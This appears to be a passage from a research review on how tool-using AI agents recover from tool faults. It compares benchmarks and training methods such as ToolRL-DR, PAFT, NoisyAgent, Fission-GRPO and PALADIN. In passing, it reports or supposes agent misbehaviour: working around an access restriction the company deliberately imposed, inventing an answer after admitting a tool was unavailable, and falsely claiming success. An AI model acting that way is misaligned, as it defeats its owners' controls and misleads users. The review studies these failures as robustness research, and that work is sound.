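In Zhou and colleagues' detailed results, o4-mini loses more than seven times as much accuracy after a rate limit as after a timeout. This fits poorly with their claim that the variation between error types is small compared with the variation between models.

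The scoring rule explains part of the difference. A model earns credit only if its next response contains the correct tool call. After a timeout on a read-only query, repeating the call is sensible. After an expired-credentials error, the same call will normally fail again, so a good agent might tell the user to log in, but the benchmark counts that as a failure. A rate limit poses a similar problem because the agent should wait before retrying, and the test gives it no way to wait.

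For one small model, Zhou and colleagues examined all 808 failures after error messages. In 47 percent of them, the model wrote only text, often advising the user to try again later. In the rest, it called the wrong tool or passed the wrong arguments. Some of the text-only responses were probably reasonable, so a drop of 29 points doesn't mean that agents behaved badly in 29 more tasks out of 100.

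In two of the six types of reward test, the correct tool has an abbreviated name, and a tool with the original full name remains in the list but counts as wrong. Models chose correctly in only 4 to 22 percent of these tasks. In the published example, the user asks for the type of a gene mutation and expresses no preference about cost or speed, yet only the tool with the shortened name counts as correct. Some of the failures may therefore come from an unclear task rather than a weakness in the model.

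Without these two types, the average reward drop shrinks from 41 to about 31 points, close to the 29 points for error messages. For o4-mini, it shrinks from 33 to 13 points, which moves misleading metadata from first place to third, behind error messages and extra tools. The top of the ranking thus depends on which tests are included in the average.

### Larger models don't lose less

Model size made little difference to robustness. The table shows three model families in which Zhou and colleagues tested two or more sizes of at least 8 billion parameters.

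| Family | Parameters | Accuracy without disturbance | Drop after errors | Drop with misleading metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 67.3% | 29.3 points | 40.9 points |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 74.9% | 25.0 points | 46.4 points |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 75.4% | 37.7 points | 36.6 points |
| LoopTool | 8 billion | 71.4% | 29.6 points | 42.9 points |
| LoopTool | 32 billion | 77.9% | 39.6 points | 50.9 points |
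| MUA-RL | 8 billion | 67.8% | 22.9 points | 40.1 points |
| MUA-RL | 14 billion | 62.8% | 20.2 points | 33.4 points |
| MUA-RL | 32 billion | 68.3% | 21.8 points | 39.7 points |

The drops of larger models look worse partly because these models start with higher scores and so have more to lose. But the larger LoopTool model also had a lower final score. After error messages, it got 38.3 percent of the tasks right, compared with 41.8 percent for the smaller one. The margin of error on each drop is about 7 points, so the table isn't enough to conclude that size makes models more fragile. It also doesn't show the steady improvement one might expect if making models larger were enough to solve the problem.

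### Comparing individual faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared timeouts, rate limits and partial responses in agents that complete whole tasks in meeting scheduling, flight booking, customer support and ordering. Code checks the final state after each task. For some faults, the injector returns an error without running the tool, and for others it runs the tool and changes the response, so the comparison covers both dropped calls and false readings.

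Rate limits did the most damage, but the success rate under them was only 2.5 points lower than under a mixture of faults. Each condition had 80 runs (20 tasks, two agent designs and two attempts), so the gap amounts to two runs, which is far too small to rank the faults, let alone the channels.

The main experiment used 480 runs for each of two models. It compared ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, with Reflexion agents, which also review their own failures. In the runs with faults, 15 to 20 percent of tool calls failed. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, so self-review didn't help here.

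Gupta also altered users' requests with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the task. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 percent. The altered requests and the tool faults each lowered success by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 points for Reflexion. The identical figures could be a coincidence, or the paper may report one comparison twice.

If Gupta's figures are right, changed requests do as much damage as tool faults, whereas in AgentRobustBench they do about a tenth as much damage as error messages. The results may differ because the studies disturbed the agents by different amounts. Zhou and colleagues replaced the first result in every transition test with an error, while Gupta let most calls through but made the requests more confusing than a simple paraphrase would.

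### How old are the models?

Both sets of results come from models well behind those of late 2026. AgentRobustBench tested open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. Its only commercial model, o4-mini, came out in April 2025, about a year and a half before Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in Li's study of duplicate writes. ReliabilityBench used GPT-4o, from May 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from the following winter.

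The order of the faults may have changed since then. In Li's study, the strongest models almost always checked what had happened after a timeout, which suggests that error messages now do less harm than they did to the older models. Plausible wrong values are still a problem, since even the recent models Yang and colleagues tested adopted about half of the false search results. A new ranking that included such values might well put false readings above error messages.

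### Does visibility or persistence matter more?

A rival view is that damage depends mainly on whether the agent can see the fault and whether a retry clears it, not on the channel. ToolMaze's results fit this view, since recovery fell from 81 percent for loud transient faults to 18 percent for silent permanent ones. In RetryRealistic, incomplete data, which produces no error, led to more than twice as many fabricated answers as a timeout.

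PlanBench-XL tests the effect of visibility more cleanly because it disturbed the same tools with both silent wrong values and visible errors. The silent wrong values did more harm in every model. The cart-pole task shows the effect of persistence most clearly. False readings that lasted two steps had almost no effect, while repeated ones brought the score to zero.

Li's comparison of identical timeouts comes closest to testing the channel's effect while holding visibility fixed. The strongest models produced duplicates in less than 1 percent of episodes both after a lost request (an action fault) and after a lost response (an observation fault), but in 56 percent when the request was late. The duplicates depended on whether a query could reveal the outcome before the agent acted again.

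Visibility doesn't fully explain the damage either. The six error messages in AgentRobustBench were all visible and all came after the first call, but the average drop ranged from 14 to 49 points. In Kraishan's study, silent wrong values barely changed the final state of the simulated services, although they may have changed what agents told their users.

The channel still affects the kind of harm. A false balance misinforms the agent, while a payment delivered twice takes money out of the account, but both count simply as failures in a success rate. Suppose that among 1,000 invoices, false balances leave 20 unpaid and double deliveries cause 10 duplicate payments. False balances cause twice as many failures, but if an unpaid invoice costs 40 and a duplicate payment costs 100, they cost 800 in total and the duplicates cost 1,000. The same reversal can happen wherever one channel produces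 fewer errors that are harder to undo.

The results suggest that a fault's visibility and persistence are better predictors of how often an agent fails than its channel. Visibility and persistence may matter partly because they affect whether the agent learns the truth before its next important action. This would explain why a brief false reading hardly disturbs the cart-pole, and why a timeout is usually harmless when a query can show what happened but dangerous when the request is still in transit.

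## Which channel trains which recovery skill?

Agents recover more often after training with faults, but the evidence doesn't show that each channel trains its own skill. What an agent learns seems to depend more on which response the training rewards or demonstrates. Several methods mainly teach an agent to retry or to follow the advice in an error message, and neither habit would keep the invoice agent from paying twice.

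### What each channel should teach

Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent on thousands of faulty tasks and rewards it whenever the supplier receives the right amount exactly once. The agent should learn whatever habits earn that reward under the faults it encounters.

| Faults in training | Skill they should train | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | doubt and cross-checking | compares a surprising balance with the list of recent payments |
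| Action | read-back and safe retrying | looks for the payment after a timeout and reuses the original key |
| Dynamics | monitoring and replanning | checks again an hour later and finds another way to pay if the bank has reversed the payment |

The match may not be this neat. In the valve example, looking at the valve after setting it helped equally against a reversed command and a slip, so action and dynamics faults might train the same habit. An agent might also learn a cruder habit that often works in any channel, such as repeating the call after every error. And training by reward can't teach an agent to prefer one behavior over another if both get the same reward. If the developer checks only that the invoice is marked as paid, an agent that pays twice gets the same reward as one that first checks whether the payment went through.

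### Training without faults can weaken recovery

A model trained with tools that always work can lose some of its ability to recover. Zhou and colleagues tested five versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on AgentRobustBench. The last column below shows each version's normal accuracy minus its average drop after an error message.

| Training | Accuracy without disturbance | Accuracy after an error message |
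|---|---|---|
| No extra tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reward, clean examples (ToolRL) | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reward, about half the examples disturbed | 65.8% | 42.6% |
| Reward, all examples disturbed | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The model that imitated clean examples almost never recovered. It had seen no example of what to do after a failure.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to answer simple map queries and calculation problems by imitating clean examples. Before this training, the model refused 12.2 percent of the tasks that a fatal tool error had made impossible. Afterward, it refused almost none and treated the error as a normal result.

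When Lv and colleagues trained the model by reward instead, it often acknowledged that the tool wasn't available and then made up an answer anyway. They blame the reward, which was designed as if every task had a solution and so gave the model no reason to stop.

### Trying again more often

The last two rows of the table come from ToolRL-DR, Zhou and colleagues' own training method. "DR" stands for domain randomisation, a robotics technique in which developers vary a simulated environment widely so that the real one is less likely to differ from everything the robot encountered in training.

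They kept an existing recipe, ToolRL, and changed only its roughly 4,000 training examples. ToolRL uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores each answer on its tool name and arguments, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.

Every training example in the full version of ToolRL-DR contained a typo, a paraphrase, a confusing extra tool or misleading information about a tool. None contained a failed call, which the benchmark labels a transition fault. The model's accuracy still fell by only 23.1 points when a call returned an error message, about 27 percent less than ToolRL's drop of 31.5 points.

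The comparison with ToolRL somewhat overstates the method's benefit. Without any tool training, the model lost only 23.7 points, so ToolRL had increased the loss and ToolRL-DR brought it back to about its original size. The disturbed examples still made the model 4 points more accurate after errors than it was before any tool training. Using them for the whole training set instead of half brought no further gain on this measure.

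Zhou and colleagues sorted the small model ToolRL's 808 failures after error messages by type. There were 1,194 tests, 199 for each of six error messages. With ToolRL-DR, omitted calls fell from 47.0 to 34.2 percent of failures, while wrong calls rose from 53.0 to 65.8 percent. The total number of failures also fell, so the counts are easier to interpret than the percentages.

| Response to the error message | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
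|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

ToolRL-DR gave up 140 fewer times, which led to a net 106 more correct calls and 34 more wrong ones. When it called a tool, it was right 52 percent of the time, up from 47 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying more often. Zhou and colleagues likewise attribute it to a more persistent retry policy.

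Even the small rise in accuracy isn't evidence of better diagnosis, because the model had practised choosing among confusing tools, which would help it write the right call whatever the error meant. The benchmark also counts a request to log in as a failure, so understanding an expired-credentials error would not have raised the model's score.

Persistence works in this test because the first call never reached a tool. If a payment is late rather than lost, trying again can pay the supplier twice, as Li's experiments showed. If the fault is permanent, each retry wastes time. If the company has deliberately denied the agent access to an account, a persistent agent may look for a way around the restriction. Training only on dropped calls would therefore be risky, because an agent that always retried would never be penalized.

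### Correcting a call and knowing when to stop

Lv and colleagues come closest to testing what each kind of disturbance teaches on its own. Their method, Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), trains a model to imitate examples, 30 percent of which contain one of three alterations:

- A tool's reply contains unexpected feedback, such as a notice that the tool or a value is out of date. The example then shows the corrected call.
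- A tool returns a fatal error and no alternative exists. The example ends with a refusal.
- Tools have new names or reworded descriptions, and the model has to rely on what they do.

They trained a separate model on each alteration and another on all three, then tested every model on four difficult tasks. In the first, a familiar tool is still listed, but its description forbids using it. In the second, a reply tells the agent to use a different tool. In the third, two tools must run in the opposite order from training. In the fourth, a fatal error occurs and the model should refuse. The first three columns show the change in accuracy from unaltered tasks, in points.

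| Added to the clean examples | Forbidden tool | Redirection | Reversed order | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected feedback | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Fatal errors | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Renamed tools | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Practice with unexpected feedback nearly eliminated the loss from redirection but hardly taught the model to refuse. Practice with fatal errors taught it to refuse but did little to reduce the loss from redirection. Lv and colleagues conclude that adapting to an error and recognising an impossible task are separate skills.

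Faults in the same channel can require different recovery skills. When a service withdraws a tool, it may or may not name a replacement. Both cases are dynamics faults, because the call arrives and the service no longer handles it as before. But the agent should switch tools if a replacement is named and stop if none is, and practice with one case did little to help with the other.

After training on fatal errors alone, the model lost less accuracy under redirection than the model trained only on clean examples, so learning to refuse did not make it give up at every error.

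These results are strong, but the test was narrow. A model needs to do little diagnosis to follow a notice that names the right tool. The training examples also included such notices, although Lv and colleagues generated them without knowing the test's specific variations. The tasks were simple and synthetic, and all the models started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

### Do false readings teach doubt?

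Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Act under Noise* that their agent made fewer calls. This is surprising if observation faults train cross-checking, because an agent that has practised with them might then be expected to look more things up.

The NoisyAgent method trains agents by reward in simulated services. It alters some tool replies by replacing them with errors, cutting them short, inserting wrong information or adding irrelevant detail. These are observation faults because the tool call itself is unchanged. NoisyAgent also makes some simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded. At the end of each task, another model scores the result against a list of requirements.

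The agent attempts each task 64 times, and at most half of the attempts contain noise. Training makes the noise more severe when the agent's success rate in noisy attempts comes within five points of its rate in clean ones. It compares noisy attempts only with one another, so the agent isn't penalised just because an attempt was harder.

On AgentNoiseBench, which many of the same researchers had built, agents trained with noise did better than agents trained with the same algorithm but no noise. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, success was 36.4 percent versus 31.8 percent in noisy retail tasks, and 21.5 percent versus 16.0 percent in noisy food-delivery tasks. Success on clean tasks also rose slightly.

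In the noisy retail tasks, the model averaged 13.9 tool calls before training, 13.7 after ordinary training and 11.4 after training with noise. It also wrote about twice as much text. In clean tasks, all three versions made around seven calls. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to fewer redundant calls. The agent could still have cross-checked more, if it replaced several useless retries with one good query. But they didn't measure how often it compared sources or rejected a false value, so the result supports robustness to noise but doesn't show that the agent learned to doubt tool outputs.

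Their ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, don't show which channel trains which recovery skill either. The table shows success in the noisy food-delivery tasks.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.5% |
| Noise at a fixed level throughout training | 20.0% |
| No noise | 16.0% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% |
| No training | 11.75% |

Too much noise was worse than none. No version removed only the difficult users or only the altered replies, so we can't tell which taught the agent more.

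Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test of whether training on one kind of misleading text helps with another. They trained a model on typos, paraphrases and confusing extra tools, then tested it on tools with misleading names, prices or response times. It scored 23.0 percent accuracy, compared with 18.8 percent for ToolRL. When they included misleading information in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3 percent.

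Just over a third of that 11.5-point gain therefore came without direct practice. But all of these disturbances affect the request or the tool list, so the test doesn't show whether an agent that learns to distrust a tool's name will also distrust a false balance.

### Learning from error messages

An agent also has to recover from its own mistakes, such as calling a tool with the wrong argument. These aren't channel faults, but practice recovering from them might help with channel faults if it teaches the agent to work out what an error means.

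Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, developed a method that turns a model's own failed calls into new exercises:

1. The model attempts a task eight times, and GRPO trains it on the scores as usual.
2. The method collects the wrong calls and attaches an error message to each. A fixed program writes the message if the call has the wrong format. Otherwise a second model, trained to imitate a tool's error messages, writes it.
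3. The model sees the task, its failed call and the message, and makes several new attempts. GRPO trains it on these as well.

The second round addresses a weakness of GRPO. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a simplified case where a right call scores 1 and a wrong one 0, if all eight calls are wrong, every score equals the average of 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If two of eight new attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then counts for about +1.7 and each failure for about −0.6, so the model can learn which corrections worked.

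To test whether the message's content matters, Zhang and colleagues also trained models with a single generic message to check the format, function name and parameters. The table gives accuracy on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

| Qwen3 model | Ordinary GRPO | Generic message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 17.12% | 17.75% | 20.38% |
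| 4 billion | 36.38% | 37.25% | 40.87% |
| 8 billion | 42.75% | 44.00% | 46.75% |

Practising corrections helped a little with the generic message and much more with specific ones. For the largest model, the share of tasks completed after at least one error rose by an average of 5.7 points. The share completed without any error rose by 1.75 points, so most of the benefit came from recovery. The advantage remained when ordinary GRPO received the same number of training updates.

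The specific messages may make correction too easy. The model that writes them has access to the correct call but is instructed not to reveal the answer. Human reviewers judged 96 of 100 messages acceptable, but in the paper's example of an acceptable message, a parameter "expects value OPEN", which gives the agent the correct value.

The only sign of real diagnosis comes from a single case study. In a file-moving task, the model trained with Fission-GRPO searched for a missing file before it tried again, while the untrained model repeated invalid commands and the one trained with ordinary GRPO invented a parameter. The main results don't show how often the Fission-GRPO model checked the state of the environment before retrying.

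### How much comes from training?

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on channel faults as well as bad calls and reported much larger gains. They inserted failures such as timeouts, service errors and malformed or inconsistent outputs into recorded tool-use sessions. GPT-5 then continued each session from the failure and demonstrated a recovery. Models learned to imitate more than 50,000 such sessions, with extra weight on the recovery steps.

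PALADIN also helps the agent while it works. When a call fails, the software looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and supplies the matching recovery action. An ablation removed this lookup. Another comparison used a version of CRITIC, in which a model corrects itself with outside feedback. This version had a 70 percent chance of access to the recovery instructions. The table shows the share of failures from which each model recovered.

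| Model | Original model | PALADIN without lookup | CRITIC | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 63.4% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 89.9% | 96.1% |

In the headline result, Gemma's recovery rate rose from 23.75 percent to 89.68 percent (the abstract also gives 89.86 percent). Without the lookup, Gemma recovered from 61.4 percent of failures, so more than 40 percent of the gain depended on advice looked up at the moment of failure. For all four models, CRITIC with frequent access to the instructions did better than PALADIN's training without the lookup.

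Training did more than increase the number of retries. Gemma's false claims of success fell from 71 percent of failures to about 17 percent, and the average task went from 2.1 steps to about 3.2.

However, GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the agents against guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. An agent could therefore score well by reproducing GPT-5's preferred response. Vuddanti and colleagues also report success on failures that were not in the training data, but nearly all the figures for this match those in their main results, so it's unclear whether this is a separate finding.

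PALADIN's training mixed faults from different channels, and no ablation separated them. Because GPT-5 simulated the tools, a retry also couldn't change a real bank account. We therefore can't tell from PALADIN's recovery rate whether an agent would check for an existing payment before sending another.

### Evidence from robots

In an older example from robotics, training on one channel carried over to another. Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots while an adversary interfered with their actions, then tested them without the adversary but with a different body mass, which changes the dynamics. In most of the environments, these robots coped better with the change than robots with ordinary training. They also tended to do better when nothing was disturbed.

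This fits the mathematics, since an action fault is equivalent to a change in dynamics. It also suggests that the two channels can train a shared skill. For a robot, that skill is probably moving more steadily, which keeps it away from positions where one bad push would be disastrous.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the robots needed to experience the interference during training. In one variant, the robot acted without interference but learned to value its actions as if an adversary might intervene. This gave most of the benefit when the adversary shifted each action slightly. When the adversary sometimes replaced an action completely, the robot had to experience the replacements in training. Faults in tool calls are more like these replacements, because a dropped or altered call replaces the agent's whole action.

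The method failed when the robot had to balance a pole. Tessler and colleagues suggest that either the adversary was too strong for the robot to learn the task, or settings tuned on a hopping robot didn't suit this one. NoisyAgent had a similar problem when every attempt contained noise.

The comparison with tool-using agents only goes so far, because the robots never had to find out whether an action had taken effect.

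### An experiment with one channel at a time

None of these studies trains a separate model on each of the three channels and then tests every model on all three. Such an experiment would start with five copies of the same model. Three would each train on faults from a different channel, the fourth on a mixture of faults, and the fifth without faults. All five would train on the same tasks for the same amount of training. The experiment would then test every copy on new faults from all three channels and on tasks without faults.

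The experimenter would have to match the faults so that each kind lowers the untrained model's success by about the same amount. Otherwise, the most severe kind will seem to teach the most. Each channel also needs the same mix of loud and silent, transient and persistent faults. If dropped calls always show an error and false readings never do, the experiment will compare visible faults with hidden ones instead of comparing channels.

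The reward should depend on the effect ledger, so that a second payment costs the agent something. The tests should also score the skills directly:

- Did the agent consult another source before it used a false value?
- Did it retry only when a second effect was impossible?
- Did it notice a payment that the bank reversed later?

If each channel trains its own skill, every copy should improve most on the faults it practised with. If training mainly builds persistence, practice with loud transient faults in any channel should help with such faults in the others, but it should also produce more duplicates when a write is late. If action faults and dynamics faults both train the single skill of checking the result, the copies trained on them should do about equally well on each other's tests.

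### What the training results support

| Channel | Predicted skill | Evidence from training | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | doubt and cross-checking | NoisyAgent did better with altered replies and difficult users, but made fewer tool calls | moderate for robustness, weak for cross-checking |
| Action | read-back and safe retrying | ToolRL-DR retried more after dropped calls, without practice on them | moderate for persistence, none for safe retrying |
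| Dynamics | monitoring and replanning | PAFT taught a model to switch tools when a reply told it to | strong in one small sandbox for switching, none for monitoring |
| Action or dynamics | stopping when nothing can work | PAFT's fatal errors raised refusals from 0.2 to 99.2 percent | strong in the same sandbox |
| Mixed faults | general recovery | PALADIN recovered more often, with much of the gain from advice during the task | moderate, with simulated tools and a GPT-5 grader |
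| None (the agent's own errors) | correcting a call | Fission-GRPO raised recovery by 5.7 points | moderate for correction, one case study for diagnosis |
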